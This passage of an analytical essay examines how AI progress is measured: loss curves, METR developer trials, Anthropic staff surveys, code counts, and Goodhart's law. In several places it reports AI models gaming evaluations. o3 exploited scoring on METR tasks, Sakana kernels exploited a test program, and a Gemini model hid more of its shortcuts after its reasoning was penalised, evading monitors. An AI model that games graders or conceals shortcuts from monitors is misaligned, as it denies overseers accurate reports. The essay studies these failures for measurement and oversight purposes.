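| 0.6 | 4.6× | About 100× |

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the yearly drop in loss should shrink. Steady progress would therefore look like a slowdown compared with a straight-line trend, and a steeper drop would be more surprising than that comparison suggests.

Equal drops in loss can also reflect different skills. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text are the results of difficult reasoning, and that a new model raises their probability from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by 0.045. It would fall by the same amount if the model raised the probability of every token from, say, 40% to just under 42%. The first change could transform what the model can do, while the second might be barely noticeable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes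 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### OpenAI's curve and METR's fit

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards, which could include common limits on loss. OpenAI tested 13 base models, the oldest being GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning software, reported that OpenAI's researchers had already used internal code this way for GPT-4.5 and had kept the test files out of the training data.

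Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures on behalf of METR, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, loss would fall by about 0.12 in nine months, and going from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 would take five or six months.

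The ratio is less certain than the bend because the earlier slope is close to zero. If that slope were 0.032 instead of 0.022, the speed-up would be 4.9-fold, and if it were 0.012, the speed-up would be 13-fold. Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how analysts fit the trend.

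The earlier line also averages over two very different periods. Its total fall of 0.07 to 0.09 is about the same as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, and Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. METR's figure of 7.1 therefore mostly compares 2026 with a long stall, and any recovery from a stall will look like acceleration, even if progress has only returned to its earlier pace.

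GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception to the stall. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out about a year later, so some of the fall in 2026 only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached. If GPT-5.5 needed much less compute to get there, that was real progress in efficiency, but a chart of loss against release date cannot show it. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI had found better methods or had mainly trained bigger models.

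### AI-assisted research or a backlog

AI may have caused the bend by starting to speed up pretraining research. According to 杨, Pachocki wrote that AI was starting to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. But the post gives 2027 as the earliest date for an "avalanche" of fundamental advances, which would be an odd forecast if OpenAI believed AI had already caused the sharp fall in 2026.

The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and trained a series of larger models on computing power it had not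 been able to use well before. The dates are consistent with this, since gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three to four months.

gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis, though without claiming that it is definitely true.

A backlog could produce a bend of the right size. Suppose OpenAI's researchers find enough improvements each year to lower log-perplexity by 0.05.

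| Year | Improvements found | Drop in loss of released models |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2026 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2027 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The 2026 drop is close to METR's 0.156, although research never sped up. The assumed 0.05 is also realistic, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years is just under 0.06 a year.

The backlog explanation is weakened by its reliance on an executive's remark about a new product and on what gw calls common knowledge about OpenAI's troubles. It also doesn't rule out help from AI, which may have made it easier to fix the training problems or to combine two years of findings. Still, ordinary research and spare compute can account for the curve, so the burden of proof is on anyone who reads it as evidence of AI-driven feedback.

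Later models should help settle the matter, since a company can release a backlog only once. If the steep fall continues through 2027, the backlog explanation becomes much less plausible. A return to the old pace would be harder to interpret, because the curve should also flatten as it nears the floor.

### Whether the test text distorts the curve

All of OpenAI's figures measure loss on one kind of text, its own code, and a model can get better at predicting that code without getting better in general. OpenAI trains each generation on a different mixture of data. If it increased the share of code, or added code similar to its own, loss on this test would fall more than loss on novels or news articles.

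This is why *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, used ten simple benchmarks to compare models trained on different data, rather than their loss on a fixed text. In its small-scale experiments, better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If data matters nearly as much at OpenAI's scale, changes in the training mixture could affect the curve considerably.

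A second danger is that test data leaks into the training data. Companies reuse code, so even if the test files themselves are kept out, fragments of them may exist elsewhere in OpenAI's systems and get in. If a model that would otherwise have a loss of 0.90 had memorised 5% of the test tokens perfectly, its measured loss would be 0.855. That drop of 0.045 equals two years of progress at the old pace, or three and a half months at the new one. If the test set is recent, OpenAI's own models may also have written some of the code, and later OpenAI models could predict that code unusually well.

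Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, and each is harder to predict. If a passage has a total loss of 225, the average loss per token is 0.90 with 250 tokens but 0.94 with 240, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. An error of that size would have hidden some of the progress before 2026. Correcting it would raise the earlier slope to roughly 0.033 a year and reduce METR's ratio from 7.1 to about 4.7. Measuring loss per character avoids the problem.

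Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the whole curve might be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The small size alone is probably not a serious problem, because all the models predict the same text, so much of the random error cancels out when analysts compare them. A small sample of one company's code may also not represent other text, which matters more. OpenAI could address most of these objections by publishing the same curve for several kinds of text, with loss measured per character.

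### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

This fits gw's explanation well. If Anthropic's pretraining never stalled, it had no large backlog to release, so its curve should bend less. AI-driven feedback could also differ between the companies. But both had strong AI systems in 2026, and it is not obvious why OpenAI would have benefited so much more.

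The comparison is only rough, because the companies used different test texts. One text may be more predictable than another, so a lower loss does not mean a better model. Even comparing how sharply the two curves bend requires assuming that a given improvement affects both texts similarly.

### Progress that loss does not register

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on RL, and Kaplan writes that large-scale RL greatly improved capabilities with almost no change in loss.

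GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example. An observer with access only to the loss curve would have missed nearly all of the capability gain between them. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that the two models had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. Epoch AI's table gives o3 a score of 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% confidence interval of 145 to 149, so the gain was 20 to 22 points. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that pace, the gain equals about a year and a half of progress, though OpenAI released the models only eleven months apart.

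Open-weight models show how common this is. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other pretraining data, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's choice of text. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, but if it does, about half of their progress would not show up in loss.

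If falling loss accounted for half of the growth in a capability index, a sevenfold speedup in that half would make the index rise four times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 7 = 4). But according to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a note on 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem, and they can use many on both indices. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly by using these tokens better while loss was flat, and more through pretraining in 2026, so the indices could have risen steadily throughout. In that case the loss curve did not reflect real progress before 2026 and has overstated the speed-up since.

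The error may instead be in the indices. Many of their benchmarks are close to saturation, and OpenAI links a log-perplexity of about 0.76 to mathematical discoveries that ordinary benchmark scores would not reflect.

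## Productivity trials, staff surveys and code counts

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's or developer's output. Investigators have estimated it by timing people with and without AI, asking them how much it helps, and counting the code they produce. For software work, these methods have given figures from 0.84× to 8×.

### METR's randomised trial of 2025

The best-controlled evidence is now old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed the tasks before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one, so they could not choose or split up tasks to suit the tools.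 They could use AI on 136 tasks, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

METR measured the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers had made before the coin flips. Adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%.

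The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. That 20% cut would have meant working 1.25 times as fast, but they actually took 19% more time, which meant working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They could judge their work reasonably well in general, as their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Outside experts predicted AI's effect less accurately than the developers did, with economists expecting a time saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

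With AI, the developers also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. The work took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked, which a manager counting lines would have reported as a productivity gain.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warn against applying the result to other settings or later models, and it is very weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is still relevant, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

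### Why the follow-up trial failed

The second trial, by METR (2026), began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both estimates unreliable.

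The main problem was that the developers who expected the most from AI stayed away. A growing share refused to do half their tasks without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

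A simple example shows the effect on the estimate. Imagine two equally large groups of tasks, one that AI speeds up 1.1 times and one that it speeds up 2.0 times. The average speed-up is 1.55. If developers withhold half of the second group, it becomes

(1.1 + 0.5 × 2.0) / 1.5 = 1.4

Better AI can make the error larger. A year later the two speed-ups might be 1.2 and 3.0, averaging 2.1, but developers might withhold 80% of the second group from the trial. The trial would then measure an average of 1.5. The true speed-up would have grown by 35%, but the measured one by only 7%.

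Timing tasks also became harder because some developers worked on another task while an AI agent was busy, or ran several agents at once. A developer who supervises two agents for two hours and logs two hours for each finished task appears to have worked for four hours, so a real doubling of speed doesn't show up in the data.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, which supports METR's explanation. But adding more tasks of that kind could not raise the average above 12%. The bias from withheld tasks is large only if AI would have sped them up far more than the submitted ones, as the developer's comparison of two hours with 20 suggests.

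METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. For the later trial, it cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to work without AI and makes the two trials harder to compare.

METR could instead assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. This would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent withholding, but the trial would then study work that the developers had not chosen. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to work without AI.

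### Anthropic's staff surveys

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI. In November 2025 Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.5, most of them recruited from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks and then estimated how much it raised their productivity. The median estimate was a gain of 100%, or 2×, but a few very large estimates pulled the mean up to 220%, or 3.2×.

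In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, staff compared their output using the model with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median estimate was about 4× as much output with the model. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the question.

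The rise from 2× to 4× does not show that uplift doubled in four months. The first group was small and consisted mostly of enthusiasts, who may have given higher answers than other staff would have. If so, uplift across the company grew by more than the two figures suggest. But the first group tested the model for hours before answering, and the larger group may have given more casual estimates. Chance can also shift the average in such small groups. In a survey of 16 staff about Opus 4.6, a stronger model than Opus 4.5, the mean was lower, at about 2.5×, and answers ranged from 1.3× to 8×.

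Anthropic also used these surveys in its safety decisions. In November 2025 it planned to rule out dangerous research ability if the median was below 3× and most respondents doubted that the model could replace a junior researcher. Mythos Preview's 4× was above that limit. Anthropic had said the limit was likely to change, and by April it relied on other arguments, including that productivity does not translate directly into progress.

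METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6, saying that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. Based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

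The objection to the sample size is strong. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model cannot replace a junior colleague, up to 17% of the whole staff could still think that it can, at 95% confidence. Choosing people for their heavy use of AI adds a selection bias that this calculation leaves out.

### Speed is not value

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent estimated that AI let them complete tasks three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4× to 2×.

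The speed-up on tasks and the uplift in the value of work can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week with AI. She spends 30 hours on important work that would have taken 45 hours without AI, and 10 hours on charts and dashboards that would have taken 75 hours by hand but are worth only as much as 15 hours of important work without AI. All these tasks would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the speed-up is 3×. But their total value equals that of 60 hours of important work without AI, so the uplift is 1.5×. She could honestly report either figure, but only the second is much use for judging research progress.

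Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. In the two cases where it could see public results of the work, it was confident that the person had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

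Dividing the answers by 1.5, the overestimate in the 2025 trial, would reduce Anthropic's 4× to 2.7× and its 2× to 1.3×, but there is little reason to think that the same correction applies to different people using much better tools. A constant exaggeration would not distort the growth that surveys show, but a changing exaggeration could produce a false acceleration or hide a real one.

METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, using larger samples, and questioning managers or people who study productivity. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. Its respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and predicted 2.5× for March 2027. They gave the first figure from memory, so the apparent growth depends on how well they remember working with older tools.

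### What a true 4× would imply

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works out what would follow if the survey result were literally true. In the strictest sense, a 4× uplift means that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast without AI. This is a much stronger claim than that current tasks would take four times as long without AI, since people may be doing some of those tasks only because AI has made them easy.

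The essay uses two formulas, in which *L* is this strict kind of uplift and *C* is the growth in computing power for experiments:

research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

overall progress = (2/3 × research speed) + 1/3

The second formula assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. With *L* = 4 and no extra computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 5.3×.

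Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40×, roughly ten times what it had observed. By Redwood Research's formulas, a 40× uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. The essay is very sceptical of Anthropic's claim and calls for the company to publish its model or have outsiders review it. The disagreement depends largely on the exponent for labour, which the essay acknowledges is uncertain.

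| Exponent for labour | Overall progress with 4× uplift | Overall progress with 40× uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.3× | 2.3× |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 5.4× |
| 0.70 | 2.1× | 9.2× |

The author considers all three exponents at least somewhat plausible. With the lowest, Anthropic's claim is close to correct. A company limited mainly by computing power could therefore have a large uplift but only modest acceleration.

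The author did not believe the 4×, and guessed that the true uplift in April 2026 was about 1.55×, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. A true 4× would have cut the author's median forecast for automated coding from four years to 1.3 years, mainly by implying that models were already more capable than the author had thought. But finding a result surprising is only a limited reason to reject it. The author's stronger objection was that when Anthropic first published the figure, readers did not know what question the staff had answered or how long they had spent on it.

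### Counting the code

Companies can count code without asking anyone's opinion. *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

The share of code written by AI depends on which code the company counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim by Dario Amodei and estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines. The share was probably closer to 90% when the count included all useful code, such as single-use scripts. An observer who compared the 50% for merged code with a later 90% for all code would see a large increase even if nothing had changed.

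The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure speed. If an engineer who used to type every line now dictates every line to Claude and takes just as long, the share goes from 0% to 100% with no uplift. Because the share can't exceed 100%, a small rise near the top can reflect a large increase in output. If people keep writing the same number of lines themselves, a rise from 80% to 90% means total output has doubled.

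Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude writes 80% of that code, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the 2024 total, yet engineers are unlikely to be typing more than before. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated files and that its system misses some of Claude's work, so Claude's true share is probably above 80%.

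The eightfold figure is an average, so a few people could account for most of the increase. If 10% of contributors produced 71 times as much code as before and everyone else's output stayed the same, the average would rise eightfold. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

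In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's first time-horizon paper, tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. The note gives Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. It begins with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = N^β × O^(1−β)

*Y* is the value of a researcher's output, *N* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of everything else, such as planning and interpreting experiments, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. With half of working time spent on coding, the uplift is

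8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If coding instead took up a third of researchers' time, the uplift would be exactly 2, and if it took up 70%, the uplift would be 4.3.

The formula also assumes that code can partly replace other work, for instance when a researcher runs many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, more code is useless without more of the other work, and vice versa. Substitution gets easier as σ rises. Cobb-Douglas corresponds to σ = 1. Kwa recalculated the uplift for other values, assuming that researchers divide their time optimally.

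| σ | Coding speed-up needed to get eight times the code | Share of time now spent on coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code cannot replace other work, researchers spend less time coding, so only a very large coding speed-up could have produced eight times the code. If it can, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects balance at around 7.4 times the code, which is partly a coincidence. At 20 times the old output, values of σ between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.4× to 6.0×.

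If code and other work were perfect complements (σ = 0), the model could not explain the data, because useful code could at most double. Kwa treats this as evidence that they are not such strict complements. A sceptic could instead conclude that researchers are producing a lot of code that does little for their research. The line count cannot show which is right, because the model assumes that people write extra code only when it is the best use of their time.

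Kwa next modelled a case in which AI speeds up low-stakes code eightfold but high-stakes code only twofold. The uplift falls to between 2.33× and 2.66×, depending on how much of researchers' coding was low-stakes before AI.

AI may write more lines to do the same job, which the estimate so far doesn't account for. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who had finished tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.83 times as much code when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase after adjusting for the extra lines, and lowers the uplift to between 1.84× and 2.08×.

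Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Anthropic's output per person had already reached 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8.0 times that old level in the next two quarters. Newer models don't seem much wordier, so most of the later rise must have another cause. But engineers who no longer have time to read the code may stop noticing that it is bloated.

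Some of the extra code may be concise but barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for diagramming a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics to check a single point. Anthropic's essay describes a more valuable case, in which Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it without AI, so counting four years of saved labour would greatly exaggerate the gain.

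Nate Rush, a co-author of the 2025 trial, thinks these problems could undermine the whole estimate. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and only about half of it has much value, the real increase is 8 / (1.5 × 2), or about 2.7-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.6× under the basic formula. Kwa's central estimate is still about 2.5×. The basic formula may also underestimate the uplift, because it leaves out any speedup from AI in the other half of the job. If AI made that half 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83× to 3.22×.

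### From coding speed to the rate of progress

Kwa's basic formula and Redwood Research's two formulas together link lines of code to overall progress. The table assumes constant computing power.

| | Every line counts | Corrected for wordiness (1.83×) | Rush's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in real code | 8.0× | 4.4× | 2.7× |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8× | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| Research speed | 1.8× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
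| Overall AI progress | 1.5× | 1.3× | 1.2× |

Eight times as much code makes progress only about 50% faster, even if every line is as good as before. AI can therefore write most of a company's code, and the company's engineers can produce eight times as much, while the pace of progress is far from doubling.

Faster coding may not lead to more useful code when people have to check the result. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. AI reviewers could remove this limit, but only if engineers can trust them to catch serious mistakes.

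More code may not produce more research, because someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic says its staff now generate far more ideas than they can pursue. Faster coding helps them test those ideas without improving the ideas themselves.

Faster researchers also need computing power to test ideas at a large scale, so a large uplift may have little effect without more chips. But Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which on Redwood Research's formula speeds up research 1.6 times even if AI gives no help. Anyone who credited the whole speed-up to AI would be raising a false alarm, while looking only at uplift could mean missing very rapid progress. In Kwa's example, eight times the computing power and a 3.5× uplift together make research five times as fast, although AI accounts for only a doubling.

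Finally, faster research may not raise the rate of progress for long, because good ideas can get harder to find. Redwood Research deliberately left this effect out of its formulas. The formulas also compare the present with a world without AI, whereas acceleration is measured against the recent past. If AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.2 last year and by 1.5 this year, progress has sped up by 25% since last year, not 50%.

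## What happens to a measure once developers are judged on it

Line counts, test scores and loss curves are most reliable when nobody gains by changing them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern in past data tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is looser and applies far more widely.

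*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which pursuing a measure can break its link with the goal. All four affect measures of AI progress, and only the adversarial one requires someone whose aims conflict with those of the people using the measure.

### Four ways a measure breaks

In the regressional mechanism, choosing high scores also means choosing lucky ones. The simplest model is

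M = G + noise

where *M* is the measured score and *G* is true ability. If ability and noise vary equally and both follow bell curves, a model that scores 8 points above average is, on average, only 4 points better. This affects Anthropic's search for acceleration, which fits trend lines to models that set records on its index, because a lucky score is more likely to set a record. A constant amount of luck would not change the slope. But if a company started testing more versions before each release, luck would grow and progress would seem to speed up.

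*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from optimizing a measure depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. If they are common enough, pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal or even damages it. Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer had this problem because kernels that exploited the test program could appear far faster than any legitimately improved kernel.

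The extremal mechanism appears when a measure goes outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. A saturated benchmark similarly understates the ability of a very strong model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers extremal error harder to anticipate than regressional error because the change can be sudden. Lines of code are another example. When programmers typed everything themselves, one who merged 20% more code than usual had probably done more work. Nobody had experience of engineers who merge eight times as much, and such engineers may not have time to read it all.

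In the causal mechanism, the measure and the goal rise together, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of answers as an example. Informative answers tend to be better and longer, so an automatic scorer can learn to favour length. Training against that scorer then produces longer answers that are no better. The share of code written by AI has the same weakness, because a manager could raise it by ordering staff to use AI more, without any gain in output.

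In the adversarial mechanism, someone who knows the measure manipulates it for other aims. The usual illustration, which may be a legend, is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed the snakes. An AI developer has a similar incentive when a high ranking brings customers. AI models can also manipulate a measure. The 2022 paper on reward models treats this as unlikely in its own experiments, because its models were too weak, but possible with later ones. In 2025, o3 exploited the scoring in 30% of its attempts at METR's research tasks.

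### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Some of the best evidence on how developers respond to a ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a website run by the organisation LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with a formula for the chance that model A beats model B:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time.

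*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that LMArena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a typical error of 10 points. The best rating would then be about 20 points too high on average, compared with 8 or 9 points if there were only three versions. If the versions differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of about three private versions at a time and want LMArena to publish every score permanently. Collecting fresh votes after the company had chosen a version would remove the excess due to luck, but not the effect of tuning a model to voters' tastes.

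Access to the voting data may matter more. Google received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Against a fixed opponent, that increase corresponds to about 200 rating points, ten times the gain from luck in the example. The experiment shows how much a company could gain by training this way, but it doesn't show that any company did.

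LMArena had also quietly retired 205 models, although its official list named only 47. These retirements make it harder to measure progress, because ratings of old and new models are comparable only if enough contests link them. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena, and they disclosed this. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the analysis, and much of the voting data is public.

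The Llama 4 release showed how much higher a tuned version of a model can rank than the version released to the public. In April 2025 Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second in the Arena. The rating was for an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. Someone relying on the Arena that week would have thought open models had almost caught up with the best closed ones.

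LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to please voters, and it updated its rules. It rejected much of Singh and colleagues' criticism, arguing that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could test them, and that a company that chose to submit more versions gained no unfair advantage. The first argument explains why LMArena kept the scores private, but the objection remains that the published score may be the luckiest of many.

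LMArena agreed to change how it chooses which models to show, and later made its default ranking adjust for the length and formatting of answers, which should reduce the reward for long answers. But *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings still measure how persuasive a model is to typical users with typical questions. AI research involves long tasks whose results are hard to judge quickly, so a rise in the ranking is weak evidence of AI-driven feedback.

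### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A measure can become misleading even when nobody tries to game it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which looked like a large improvement, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

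This is an example of the causal mechanism, because the penalty applied to the evidence of shortcuts instead of the shortcuts themselves. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed one shortcut in nine before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same error could create false progress on a benchmark, because testers read models' reasoning to find exploits. Suppose a model exploits the grader in 30% of its attempts, each exploit turns a failure into a pass, and testers reject every pass in which the model mentions an exploit. If 11.2% of the exploits go unmentioned, about 3 percentage points of false passes remain in the score. If 36.4% go unmentioned, about 11 points remain. The corrected score would rise by seven or eight points although the model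 was no better.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

High scores attract customers and investors, so developers usually have reason to exaggerate them. The incentive reverses when crossing a threshold brings legal duties or requires a company to stop.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. If such a rule counted only pretraining, a developer planning 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could use 0.9 × 10²⁵ for pretraining and the rest for reinforcement learning. The model would fall below the threshold with no reduction in total training.

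The EU counts training compute cumulatively, which should prevent this move. But a developer can also give a finished model more computing power per answer, which greatly lengthened time horizons in AISI's cybersecurity tests without extra training.

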